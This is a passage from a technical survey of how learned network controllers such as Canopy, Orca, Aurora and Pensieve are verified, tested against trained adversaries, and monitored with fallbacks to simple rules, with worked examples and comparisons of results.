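### Pushing a range of delays through the network

To check a property, Canopy takes a range of delays and calculates a range that must contain the controller's output. It uses interval bound propagation, a simpler method related to the forward pass in vegas. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had shown that the method is fast enough to use throughout training, since it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

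The method stores each range as a centre c and a radius r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b gives

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weights with their minus signs removed. A ReLU never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so the method applies it to the two ends of the range and works out the new centre and radius from the results.

A made-up controller with one input, the delay d, and one output, the change in window a, shows how this works:

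a = 0.8 − ReLU(2d − 1) − 2 × ReLU(1 − d).

The high-delay rule covers d from 0.75 to 1, an interval with a centre of 0.875 and a radius of 0.125. Then 2d − 1 has a centre of 0.75 and a radius of 0.25, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. Similarly, 1 − d has a centre of 0.125 and a radius of 0.125, so it lies between 0 and 0.25. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. The output has a centre of 0.8 − 0.75 − 2 × 0.125 = −0.2 and a radius of 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.7 and 0.3.

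The true output is −0.2 for every delay in this range, because the changes in the two ReLU terms cancel out. The controller always shrinks the window, as the rule allows, but the calculated range includes increases of up to 0.3, so it doesn't prove that the controller follows the rule. An output of 0.3 would require both ReLUs to be at their minimums at the same delay, but the first reaches its minimum at d = 0.75 and the second at d = 1.

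Cutting the range of delays into equal pieces and checking each one separately reduces this error.

| Number of pieces | Calculated output range for each piece | "Do not increase" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 to 0.3 | Unproved |
| 2 | −0.45 to 0.05 | Unproved |
| 4 | −0.325 to −0.075 | Proved |

Canopy uses five pieces during training and 50 when it measures the finished controller.

### Turning the bounds into a reward

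A plain pass or fail would be a poor training signal, because a controller that fails nearly everywhere would almost never get a reward to learn from. Canopy instead scores how much of the calculated output range lies inside the allowed region Y:

D = length of (output range ∩ Y) / length of output range.

D is 1 if the whole range is allowed and 0 if none of it is. For the toy controller at high delay, the range has length 1 and 0.7 of it is at or below zero, so D is 0.7 without cutting. With four pieces, D is 1 for every piece. A score of 0.7 does not mean that the controller behaves well for 70% of delays, since here it behaves well for all of them.

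The toy controller breaks the rule at low delay. For d from 0 to 0.25, its output lies between −1.2 and −0.7, so it always shrinks the window on a nearly empty link, and D is 0. Canopy averages the scores for the two rules, which gives 0.35 without cutting and 0.5 with four pieces.

The reward for each decision is then

(1 − λ) × Orca's own reward + λ × the average score.

The weight λ was 0.25 in the main tests. If the toy controller's ordinary reward were 0.6, its combined reward with four pieces would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.

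Yang and colleagues originally posed a stricter problem, which was to find the controller with the highest reward among those that provably satisfy the property. The weighted sum is much easier to train with, but it lets a controller satisfy the property less fully if that raises throughput enough. They acknowledge that training may not produce a controller that satisfies the property everywhere.

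The overlap score can also miss improvements. If the constant in the toy controller rose from 0.8 to 1.4, its output at low delay would lie between −0.6 and −0.1. That is much closer to satisfying the rule, but D would still be 0. A penalty equal to the largest possible decrease would reflect the improvement.

Canopy also uses the bounds less directly than Gowal and colleagues did. They trained image classifiers with the bounds in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the training algorithm could calculate how each weight affected the bounds. Canopy reduces the bounds to one number in the reward, and the controller has to learn by trial and error what raises it.

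### How many decisions Canopy could certify

Yang and colleagues trained Canopy on 256 emulated links in parallel, each with a constant speed between 6 and 192 Mbps. They tested it on 22 traces with changing speeds. They constructed 18 of these, and the other four were real-world traces, including recordings from commercial mobile networks. At every decision in a test, they divided the range of delays into 50 pieces and counted how many they could prove safe. The figures below are the lowest and highest averages across trace types and buffer sizes.

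| Rule | Pieces proved, Canopy | Pieces proved, Orca | Decisions with all 50 proved, Canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not increase | 54–69% | 24–44% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: do not decrease | 67–75% | 14–43% | 62–71% |

The verifier proved all 50 pieces for Canopy 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for Orca. The gap was larger for robustness, where it proved all the pieces at 44% to 70% of decisions for the controller trained for that property, and at fewer than 5% for Orca.

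Ordinary training seems to make Orca worse in this respect. As its own reward rose during training, its score on the performance property fell, so an engineer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

Some of Orca's unproved pieces may be safe, like the toy controller at high delay. Gowal and colleagues point out that a network trained against one kind of bound becomes easy to verify with that particular kind, so they used an exact solver to compare their networks fairly with others. Yang and colleagues compared Canopy and Orca using the bounds that Canopy had trained against, which favours Canopy. Using 50 pieces tightens the bounds and should reduce this advantage, but telling how much of the gap is real would require an exact solver.

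### What each certificate covers

Each certificate covers a single decision at one moment in one test. Only the delay readings vary, within an interval, while the throughput, the loss rate, the other inputs and Cubic's suggested window stay fixed at their values from that moment. If any of these fixed values changes, the certificate no longer applies.

The 54% to 69% in the table is therefore a share of the pieces checked at the states that these 22 traces produced. Yang and colleagues describe such results as proofs for a "substantial fraction of the input space", which could suggest that they searched all possible states. whiRL's proofs about Aurora are broader because they hold for every state within the stated limits. However, Canopy's network is larger, with 512 hidden neurons to Aurora's 48, and its training reduces faults, which whiRL only reports.

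Fixing the other inputs can also produce inconsistent states. One of Orca's inputs is the smoothed round-trip time, which rises when packets wait in a queue. If the queue is empty when the check runs, the high-delay rule tests a state with a long queuing delay and a short round-trip time. Some certificates may therefore cover states that cannot occur, and some failures may arise only in such states.

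Canopy also cannot check properties that span a sequence of decisions, such as whether a sender on an idle link eventually speeds up. Yang and colleagues explain that this would require a model of how the network responds, and such models generally rest on strong assumptions.

### Delay and utilisation

Certificates are of little use if the controller performs badly, so Yang and colleagues also measured delay and the share of the link that each controller used. For delay, they reported the 95th percentile, which only 5% of delays exceed.

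On links with small buffers, this figure was 7% to 38% lower for Canopy than for Orca. Canopy also used slightly more of the link, by 0.1% on the constructed traces and 5% on the real ones. It lost 18% and 30% fewer packets, respectively, probably because the high-delay rule stops the window growing before the buffer overflows.

With large buffers, Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 29% to 78% lower, but it used 7.5% less of the link on the real traces. The low-delay rule encourages a controller to keep its window up only once the queue has mostly drained. On a fast-changing mobile link with a large buffer, spare capacity can appear and go unused before then.

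Canopy fell between the hand-written methods in delay and link use. Its 95th-percentile delays were 13% to 84% lower than Cubic's, and it used 2% to 7% more of the link than TCP Vegas, which slows down as soon as delay rises. In three of the four combinations of trace type and buffer size, its delays were 12% to 37% lower than BBR's, but it used slightly less of the link.

With 5% noise in the delay readings, Orca's use of the link fell by as much as 18% on some traces, while that of Canopy's robustness controller never fell by more than 2%. The noise occasionally helped Orca by changing a bad decision.

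A later test was less favourable to Canopy on delay. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary against congestion controllers and also ran the controllers without it. On Canopy's real-world traces, Canopy used 91% of the link and Orca 83%, but Canopy's average queuing delay was 35% higher than Orca's. Chen and colleagues describe Canopy as trained for robustness, so they may not have tested the controller trained to keep delay down. Their buffers also differed in size from those in the Canopy paper.

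### The cost of checking during training

The performance property has two rules with five pieces each, so every training step calls the verifier ten times. Training ran at 6.2 epochs per second, about a fifth of Orca's 29.6. With ten pieces per rule, that dropped to 3.4.

A controller trained with a single piece had 95th-percentile delays 1.88 times as high as one trained with five, presumably because the bounds were too loose to guide it. Training with ten pieces reduced delay by another 27% but also lowered utilisation.

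Raising λ had a similar effect. At λ = 0.5, delay was 32% lower and utilisation 8.2% lower than at 0.25. At 0.75, the reductions were 42% and 10.1%. An engineer who wants more certified decisions from this method therefore has to accept lower link utilisation.

### Whether a simple override would do

An engineer could enforce the performance property without a verifier. If every recent delay reading is above 0.75 and the network outputs a larger window, a short piece of code can keep the old window. A similar check can enforce the low-delay rule. With these two checks, Orca would obey the property at every decision, whereas Canopy achieves partial certificates.

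Training may still have an advantage, because a controller that learns the rules can adjust the rest of its behaviour to suit them, while an override only blocks individual actions. Yang and colleagues compared Canopy only with ordinary Orca, Cubic, Vegas and BBR, so finding out whether this matters would require a further comparison with Orca plus the override.

The case for training is stronger for robustness, because an override receives only the noisy reading and cannot determine what the controller would have done with the correct one.

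*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives more general reasons to avoid overrides. Some requirements, such as that no job should wait forever, are hard to enforce one decision at a time. An override can also slow down a neural network that engineers chose for its speed, and they must update the override whenever the network changes.

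### Ouroboros: retraining until the proof succeeds

Ouroboros also combines training with verification, but it continues until the network satisfies the whole property. It trains a network, runs a verifier on it, adds any counterexamples to the training data with corrected answers, and trains again. It collects several counterexamples per round and samples more points around them, because it is hard to locate the boundary from one failure. Before verifying again, it tests the network on old counterexamples and skips the computationally intensive proof if the network still gets them wrong.

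Wei and colleagues applied this to five networks used in databases, memory management and storage. One predicts how long a storage request will take, and must never predict a shorter time because the queue is longer. Another estimates how many rows a database query will return, and must not give a higher estimate for a narrower query.

All five networks passed. The table covers the four for which the paper compares accuracy on ordinary test data.

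| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Ouroboros | Training time, ordinary | Training time, Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of memory objects | 86.0% | 87.6% | 5 s | 25 s |
| Rows returned by a query | 88.9% | 88.0% | 19 s | 43 s |
| Storage delay | 96.1% | 97.7% | 3 s | 47 s |
| Membership of a set | 99.9% | 99.5% | 1 s | 474 s |

Accuracy hardly changed, so for these tasks the main drawback of the proof was the extra training time. But not every network that passed was worth using. The set-membership network wrongly reported that an item was in the set 2.2% of the time, down from 56.2% with ordinary training. A conventional data structure for the same job had an error rate of 2.0%, used a sixth of the memory and answered in 3 microseconds instead of 85.

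Wei and colleagues also tried an approach closer to Canopy's, replacing the added counterexamples with a penalty based on the verifier's bounds. They trained the same database network both ways. It passed verification after 4 hours with the counterexamples, but had still not passed after 24 hours with the penalty. The comparison covers only one network, but it suggests that a penalty is a slow way to reach a complete proof.

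Canopy cannot copy this method directly, because the method needs a correct answer for each counterexample. The right position of a record in a database is known, but nobody knows the best congestion window for a given state. Ouroboros partly solves this problem with a loss that depends only on the limit. If the output should be below 10, it adds a loss of max(output − 10, 0), which pushes the output down only as far as the limit. The same idea could work for Canopy's high-delay rule, with the loss equal to any increase in the window. Unlike the overlap score, this loss would always increase with the size of the violation.

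### Guarantees that cover several steps

Researchers who train controllers for physical systems try to guarantee behaviour over time. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, also propagate bounds through the network during training, but their guarantee covers the controller and the system it controls together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs a controller that has already failed. The decision to change may come several steps before the violation, so ReachECO computes which states could follow a repair and uses them to constrain the repair.

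Such methods need a model of the system. Engineers can often derive one from the laws of physics for a machine, but not for an Internet path. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a hand-designed or learned model of the network to Canopy. CCAC's model of a path is one candidate, although Canopy would have to use it throughout training.

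## CCLab: testing congestion controllers with a trained adversary

Engineers can test a controller without a model of the Internet by running it on an emulated link and searching for conditions in which it performs badly. *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to generate such conditions for video streaming and congestion control. CCLab, which Chen and colleagues built in 2026, uses the same idea to compare learned controllers with hand-written ones.

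### The adversary and its limits

The adversary is a second learning agent that runs alongside the controller. At each step, it receives measurements of the connection and makes one change. In the first experiment, it alters the controller's reading of the minimum round-trip time, which many controllers use to estimate the path's delay without queueing. The altered reading can differ from the true one by up to 5%, or by up to 50% in a harsher test.

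In the second experiment, the adversary sets the link's bandwidth, between 1 and 96 Mbps, and does not change the readings. An early version jumped between those extremes from one step to the next, which would defeat any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step, measured over a short window, to 48 Mbps. The resulting traces are still harsh, because this limit is half the full range.

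They first rewarded the adversary with the negative of the reward used to train Orca and Canopy. The results were hard to compare. This adversary hurt Orca and Canopy mainly by lengthening the queue, but it hurt BBR and Vegas by lowering their use of the link, which also shortened the queue. Any sender can reduce delay by sending less, so BBR and Vegas might only have moved to a different compromise. The final reward removes this ambiguity:

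R = −U + R_delay.

U is the share of the link in use. R_delay is a penalty equal to −α when both the latest queuing delay and the average of the last few are below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the controller's average queuing delay without the adversary. Suppose it is 12 ms and α is 0.5. Then 60% utilisation with a 5 ms queue gives a reward of −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, while 80% utilisation with a 15 ms queue gives −0.8. The adversary therefore learns to find conditions in which the controller wastes capacity even though its queue is at least as long as usual.

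The tests sent real packets over an emulated link with a fixed delay of 10 ms and a buffer that could hold twice as much data as the link carries in one round trip.

### False delay readings

The first experiment used the constructed traces from the Canopy paper, four to train the adversary and 14 to test it. The table shows the share of the link each controller used.

| Controller | Accurate readings | Adversary, up to 5% | Adversary, up to 50% | Random errors |
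|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 70.0% |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 72.6% |

At the 50% limit, Canopy lost about 3 percentage points, Orca 8, Vegas between 10 and 11, and BBR 15. With random errors, whose size the paper does not give, BBR lost 9 points and Vegas less than 1. BBR therefore seems sensitive to noise in general, while Vegas lost much only when the errors came at bad moments.

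BBR estimates how much data the path can hold by multiplying the minimum round-trip time by its bandwidth estimate, so a false round-trip time directly distorts the result. Orca and Canopy both rescale a window that Cubic computes. Because Cubic ignores delay, part of each controller is immune to this attack. Chen and colleagues did not test a learned controller without Cubic, such as Aurora, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of Cubic.

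### Hard bandwidth traces

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers and kept the worst trace from each. They then ran all six controllers on all six traces. As a baseline, they averaged each controller's results over ten random traces within the same limits. The four hand-written controllers included TCP Illinois, which reacts to both loss and delay, and TCP LP, which is meant for low-priority background transfers.

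| Controller | Random traces | Trace aimed at it | Worst of the six traces | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that learned controllers are more robust. The ranking changes if each controller is tested only on the trace from the adversary trained against it. Cubic then loses 7.7 points, while Orca loses 10.1 and LP about the same as Orca. Counting all six traces is reasonable, because a trace that harms a controller matters whichever adversary found it. But the adversary trained against Cubic missed a permitted trace that was 11 points worse, and the one trained against LP missed one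 that was 19 points worse. The adversaries trained against Orca and Canopy may also have missed bad traces.

Part of every drop also comes from comparing the average over ten random traces with a single trace chosen because it was the worst. The worst of the random traces would have been a fairer baseline.

The ranking also does not account for delay. On the trace aimed at Cubic, Orca and Cubic used nearly the same share of the link, but Orca's average queuing delay was 72 ms, compared with 44 ms for Cubic.

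### Why Orca and Canopy kept more of the link

Chen and colleagues found that learned controllers adjusted their congestion windows less smoothly than the others on the trace aimed at Canopy, the opposite of what the researchers first guessed. The average change in the window was above 6,500 for Orca and Canopy, 180 for Cubic and below 1,000 for the other three. The learned controllers also changed their windows the most on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large windows.

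Their second explanation is that learned controllers respond faster. In two plots, Orca's window rises and falls with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's follows it only loosely. The explanation is plausible but rests on one example, and they did not calculate how closely each window tracked the bandwidth. Large adjustments alone do not explain the results, because Canopy made the largest ones on this trace but used slightly less of the link than Illinois.

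TCP LP's failure is easier to explain. The trace that targets it repeatedly rises to a peak and falls. LP raises its window slowly and does not slow down enough after each peak, so a queue builds over several cycles. Once the smoothed delay passes a threshold, LP cuts its window sharply. It then grows the window back slowly, and the queue builds again before LP reaches the available bandwidth. Orca used 93% of the link on the same trace. But LP's designers meant it to back off at the first sign of a queue, so its 30-point drop is weak evidence about hand-written controllers in general.

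### Retraining Orca on the hard traces

Gilad and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial conditions could help make learned network protocols more robust. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training with adversarial traces mixed into the ordinary ones, with a 20% chance of drawing an adversarial trace each time. On the trace aimed at Orca, its utilisation rose from 85.49% to 91.66% and its queuing delay fell from 62 to 58 ms.

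On the constructed traces from the Canopy paper, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queuing delay rose from 14 to 21 ms. The figures for ordinary conditions are also inconsistent. The CCLab paper reports 94% for the original Orca on these 18 traces but 81% on 14 of them in the first experiment, and the other four traces cannot account for the gap.

The result depended heavily on the mix. With a 10% chance of an adversarial trace, utilisation on the hard trace fell to 80%. With an 80% chance, utilisation on the hard trace was 90%, but the controller used only 34% of the link on random traces. With adversarial traces alone, the controller did badly on both the hard trace and random traces.

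Chen and colleagues do not say whether the trace used for this test was also used for retraining. They showed that Orca can learn to handle a known weakness, but they did not train a new adversary against the retrained Orca, and doing so might reveal another weakness just as bad.

### When the latency changes too

Another comparison, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025), had found learned controllers weaker. It compared Cubic and the third version of BBR with four learning-based controllers: Orca; Sage, trained on recordings of hand-written controllers; Astraea, whose reward includes fairness; and Vivace, which tries small rate changes and keeps those that help.

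In one test, a single sender ran for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds, the bandwidth changed to a random value between 1 and 100 Mbps, and the round-trip time of the empty path to one between 20 and 200 ms. Over 50 runs, Cubic used the most bandwidth, and BBR came close. Astraea used less than half of what was available, and Sage used the least.

Mazilu and colleagues trace this to the minimum round-trip time. If a route change raises a path's round-trip time from 20 ms to 200 ms, a controller that still uses the 20 ms minimum treats the extra 180 ms as queueing delay and slows down, although the path is empty. After one such jump, Orca's sending rate collapsed and then did not increase when more bandwidth became available.

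They repeated the test with a constant round-trip time and random packet loss of up to 5%. Orca, Sage and Astraea performed slightly better than before, while Cubic performed very poorly because it treats every loss as congestion.

These findings mostly do not conflict with CCLab's, because Chen and colleagues kept the link delay fixed. Their adversary could at most halve the minimum delay reading, whereas after the delay jumps from 20 to 200 ms, the remembered minimum is a tenth of the true one. The studies also measured performance differently. Chen and colleagues measured how far each controller fell below its own baseline, while Mazilu and colleagues compared the bandwidth each one obtained. Orca is the only learned controller in both studies.

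Chen and colleagues say learned controllers adapt better to "dynamic network conditions", but that claim is too broad given how Orca reacted to a change in latency. They also expect changes in link delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, found evidence against this for hand-written controllers. Their tool varies both bandwidth and latency, using a genetic algorithm that recombines and randomly alters the most harmful traces. It found traces on which Cubic left 46% of the capacity unused, BBR 79% and Vegas 85%. When the traces instead specified when packets could leave, without setting latency directly, the unused share was only 14% to 30%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap partly to latency and partly to the larger number of values that the second method has to search.

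Repeating CCLab's second experiment with an adversary that also controls latency would show whether Orca and Canopy keep their advantage over Cubic.

### Several senders on one link

A controller can use a link fully and still leave other senders almost no bandwidth. CCLab does not test for this, because it measures link use and queuing delay for one controller at a time. Chen and colleagues leave attacks on fairness for future work.

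Mazilu and colleagues ran pairs of senders on a shared 100 Mbps link. When the buffer held one round trip's worth of data, one Orca sender consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Pairs of Cubic senders shared the link more evenly. Astraea senders shared it well at the round-trip times used in Astraea's training, 10 to 140 ms, but less well from 160 ms up. With four Astraea senders at 200 ms, the first kept much of the link as the others joined.

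The buffer size can reverse the outcome when Orca competes with Cubic. Orca took nearly all the bandwidth with a buffer a fifth as large, but almost none with one four times as large when Cubic started first. Cubic had already filled the buffer, so Orca never measured the true minimum round-trip time. BBR also crowded out Cubic in small buffers, so the problem is not limited to learned controllers.

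The student project *Fair-Aurora* measured sharing between Aurora senders with Jain's index,

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N(x₁² + … + x_N²)],

where x₁ to x_N are the throughputs of N senders. Equal shares give 1. Two senders at 3 and 1 Mbps give 16/20 = 0.8, and if one of two senders takes everything, J is 0.5.

Two ordinary Aurora senders scored 0.90 on the fairness index. Mbrice and Liu retrained Aurora in eight ways to make it fairer, and every version scored lower. But they paired each retrained copy with an ordinary Aurora, so they did not test how two retrained copies would share bandwidth. One method subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a sender exceeded its estimated fair share. A stronger penalty raised the index from 0.81 to 0.88, but an even stronger one lowered it to 0.64. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the copy that scored 0.64 learned to speed up before the other sender arrived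 and then hold its rate.

CCLab cites the Astraea paper for an index below 0.5 when a second Aurora sender joins a first, but could not reproduce that result. Two senders cannot score below 0.5 on this index, so the original figure must come from a different set-up or be an error.

The fair-share penalty made Aurora less fair to Cubic, raising Aurora's throughput from 9.5 to 13 times Cubic's. These ratios overstate the harm to Cubic, which lost an average of 24% of its solo throughput when competing with ordinary Aurora and 33% when competing with the penalised version. These losses suggest that Cubic would have left much of the link unused even without Aurora.

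### Finding worst cases with an optimiser

An adversary that learns by trial and error may miss the worst case, as the adversaries trained against Cubic and LP did. For some hand-written methods, an optimiser can find the worst case and prove that nothing worse exists. MetaOpt, one such tool, uses an outer problem to choose the input and two inner problems to calculate what the method and the best possible solution would do with it. A solver then finds the input that maximises the difference between the two results.

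*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) gives an example in which a rule places each item in the first bin with room. MetaOpt returns items that fill 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. The rule uses three bins, one for the first two items together and one for each of the others. Pairing 49% with 51% and 1% with 51% would take only two. The example shows that the rule can waste a bin, but an engineer still has to work out why it does and which other inputs have the same effect.

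MetaOpt needs a complete mathematical description of the system, which is hard to write when the system includes neural networks. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues avoid modelling every component precisely by using gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect the result. They found that a learned system for traffic engineering, which splits traffic among the paths of a large network, could perform six times worse than the optimum. Its designers had found a much smaller gap.

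*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, a tool built mainly for controllers based on large language models but also tried on Teal, a traffic-engineering controller trained by reinforcement learning. LENS trains an adversary, as CCLab does, and needs only the ability to run the system and score the result. After a first search, it varies each part of the input separately to see which parts the damage depends on, holds those constant, and continues searching over the rest.

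Teal had scored above 99.5% on its test data. LENS found traffic for which Teal fell short of the optimum by 64.7% of the network's total link capacity. Limiting the traffic to keep it realistic reduced the largest gap to 9.4%.

### What a search can miss

When a search finds a bad case, engineers can replay the specific input that caused it and investigate. Ahmed and colleagues examined AdvNet's traces and found a Linux bug that makes a sender stop until a timer expires, and another problem that makes a sender slow down abruptly and not recover. They warn against trusting the single worst score from a noisy emulator. The worst-scoring trace among hundreds probably scored so badly partly by chance, so engineers should rerun the leading candidates before choosing one.

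Failing to find a bad case is weak evidence that a controller is safe, because a better search might find one. Alizadeh and colleagues could measure how much a search misses on a hand-written traffic rule, because MetaOpt had already computed the rule's true worst case. LENS eventually found a gap as large as MetaOpt's, but the best of the simpler search methods found one 7.3 times smaller in the same time. An engineer using only the simpler methods would have thought the rule much safer than it was. Nobody has computed the true worst case for Teal, Orca or Canopy, so they may perform worse than the worst results found so far.

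A search also doesn't measure how often a bad case occurs, which live trials such as Puffer can do for common conditions. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) looks for worst cases in a cloud system that assigns virtual machines to servers. The system uses two models trained on past examples, one to predict processor use and the other to predict how long each machine will run. The paper's optimiser, SANJESH, chooses the requests and prediction errors that harm the system's performance most, while keeping both close to the patterns in real records.

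It found cases in which the risk of overloading servers, and so having to move running machines, was up to four times the estimate from replaying three days of requests. Shuffling the requests lowered the risk only to about 3.5 times the estimate, so the combination of requests mattered more than their order. About 46% of the harmful sequences had close matches in the records, with arrival times less than 20 minutes apart.

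## Disagreement between trained copies as a warning sign

Engineers normally finish searching for a controller's worst cases before it goes into service, but the network may later produce conditions that the search never tried. Disagreement between several trained copies of the controller might be a sign that it has reached conditions it did not learn to handle.

Two copies of a network trained on the same task end up with different weights, because each starts from random weights and trains on different situations in a different order. In common situations, the reward still pushes both copies towards similar actions. In situations that never came up in training, the reward had no such effect, so their actions may differ widely. If they do, at least one copy is probably wrong, and an engineer has a reason to distrust both.

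### Switching from Pensieve to a simple rule

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a monitor that runs alongside Pensieve and hands control to the buffer-based rule when a signal of uncertainty gets too high. They compared three signals:

- **Novelty** measures whether recent throughput resembles the training traces. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, receives the average and standard deviation of recent throughput over several steps. It classifies them as familiar or unfamiliar.
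- **Policy disagreement** uses five copies of Pensieve, each of which gives a probability for every bitrate. The monitor ignores the two copies furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the other three from their own average.
- **Value disagreement** uses a single Pensieve policy and five networks that estimate its total future reward from the current state. The monitor combines their estimates in the same way.

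Policy disagreement uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p̄(a)], summed over the bitrates a, as the distance between one copy's probabilities p and the average p̄. Suppose there are two bitrates, and three copies give the lower one probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the distances are 0.37, 0 and 0.37, which add up to 0.74. If all three copies gave it 0.9, the total would be 0.

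One odd reading should not trigger a switch. The novelty monitor switches only after three unfamiliar results in a row. The other two monitors calculate the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, and switch when it stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. This is a strange choice, because copies that disagreed by a large but steady amount would have a variance near zero and would not trigger the switch.

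A low threshold makes the monitor switch away from Pensieve too often on familiar networks, where Pensieve is the better choice, while a high one leaves Pensieve in control after its decisions have become poor. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions scored the same on familiar networks, then tested them on unfamiliar ones.

They used six sets of traces: 3G recordings from Norway, 4G recordings from Belgium, and four sets of random numbers drawn from different distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six. When the training and test sets matched, Pensieve always beat the buffer-based rule. The monitored versions scored between the two, falling short of ordinary Pensieve because they sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily.

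In the other 30 combinations, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and lowest scores, but by different amounts.

| Signal | Training time | Time per decision | Scores on unfamiliar networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Highest average and highest minimum |
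| Policy disagreement | About 8 hours per copy | 3 ms | Average below random choice, minimum far below the other two |
| Value disagreement | About 4 hours per network | 4 ms | Highest maximum |

Disagreement between copies of the controller was the least useful signal and required the most training time. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies. Such copies disagree even under familiar network conditions, so the monitor has to tolerate more disagreement before it gives a warning, and it misses real trouble as a result. The value networks avoid this problem because they all assess the same policy.

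The novelty signal may have worked well partly because of the test data. Only two of the 30 combinations used real recordings for both training and testing. The synthetic throughputs were independent from one step to the next, unlike those of most real connections, so they may have been easy to recognise as unfamiliar. A gradual change on a real network could be much harder to detect.

### Choosing a copy before deployment

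Disagreement can also help an engineer decide which copy to deploy. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) is based on the premise that successful decision rules are all alike, while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. If so, copies that agree with one another throughout a range of unfamiliar inputs are likely to be good.

For Aurora, whose output is a single number, the distance between two copies N₁ and N₂ in state x is |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|. Their pairwise disagreement is the largest distance anywhere in the range of inputs Ψ:

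D(N₁, N₂) = max |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|, over every x in Ψ.

The verification engine Marabou finds this maximum by binary search. The researchers join the two copies into one network that feeds both the same input, then ask Marabou whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least a given amount. Suppose the true maximum is 9.4 and the researchers know it is below 16. Marabou finds an input with a difference of at least 8, proves that none reaches 12 or 10, and finds one that reaches 9. These four queries place the maximum between 9 and 10.

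The selection then works as follows:

1. Train many copies that differ only in their random seed, and keep those that earn a high reward under familiar conditions.
2. Calculate the pairwise disagreement for every pair.
3. Give each copy a score equal to its average disagreement with the other remaining copies.
4. Discard the quarter of the copies with the highest scores.
5. Recalculate the scores and repeat, stopping when they are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

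In a made-up example of how the scores work, copies A and B differ by at most 2, A and C by at most 9, and B and C by at most 10.

| Copy | Disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 9 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 and 10 | 6 |
| C | 9 and 10 | 9.5 |

The engineer discards C. A and B now both score 2, so the selection stops and either can be deployed.

### Sixteen copies of Aurora

Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 copies of Aurora and kept 16 that earned high rewards in the training environment. In training, the sender started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. The new conditions had a very small buffer and a starting rate of 2 to 8 times capacity, so most of the first packets were lost. whiRL had found that Aurora could fail to slow down immediately in similar conditions.

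When the researchers simulated these conditions, seven of the 16 copies performed well and nine performed badly. The training rewards would not have identified the nine, because all 16 had done well in training. The selection, which did not use the simulation results, discarded all nine, and the first four it removed were the four worst. It also discarded four of the good copies, but the three it kept included the best one.

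A second batch of 16, trained on longer episodes, contained five poor copies, and the selection removed those too. Verification took a lot of computing. The Aurora experiments needed 24,000 queries, 12 of which had not finished after 12 hours.

An engineer who can simulate the new conditions could test the 16 copies in them directly, as the researchers did to check their method. The method is more useful when the engineer can set limits on the inputs but does not know which conditions within those limits will be common. Amir and colleagues repeated the Aurora simulations with two other distributions of conditions, and the selected copies still did well.

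### Cheaper ways to measure disagreement

A gradient search might find the largest disagreement faster. It starts from one input and changes it in the direction that increases the difference between the two outputs, but it can stop short of the true maximum. For the first batch of Aurora copies, a single-step version matched the engine's answer on 70 of 120 pairs, and a version that repeated the step matched it on 104. Each underestimated the disagreement on the remaining pairs.

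These errors sometimes affected the selection. Amir and colleagues tried three rules for deciding how many copies to discard in each round. With either version of the gradient search, one rule left a poor copy of Aurora in the final group, while the other two left only good copies. On the second batch, even the single-step search led to a good selection under every rule.

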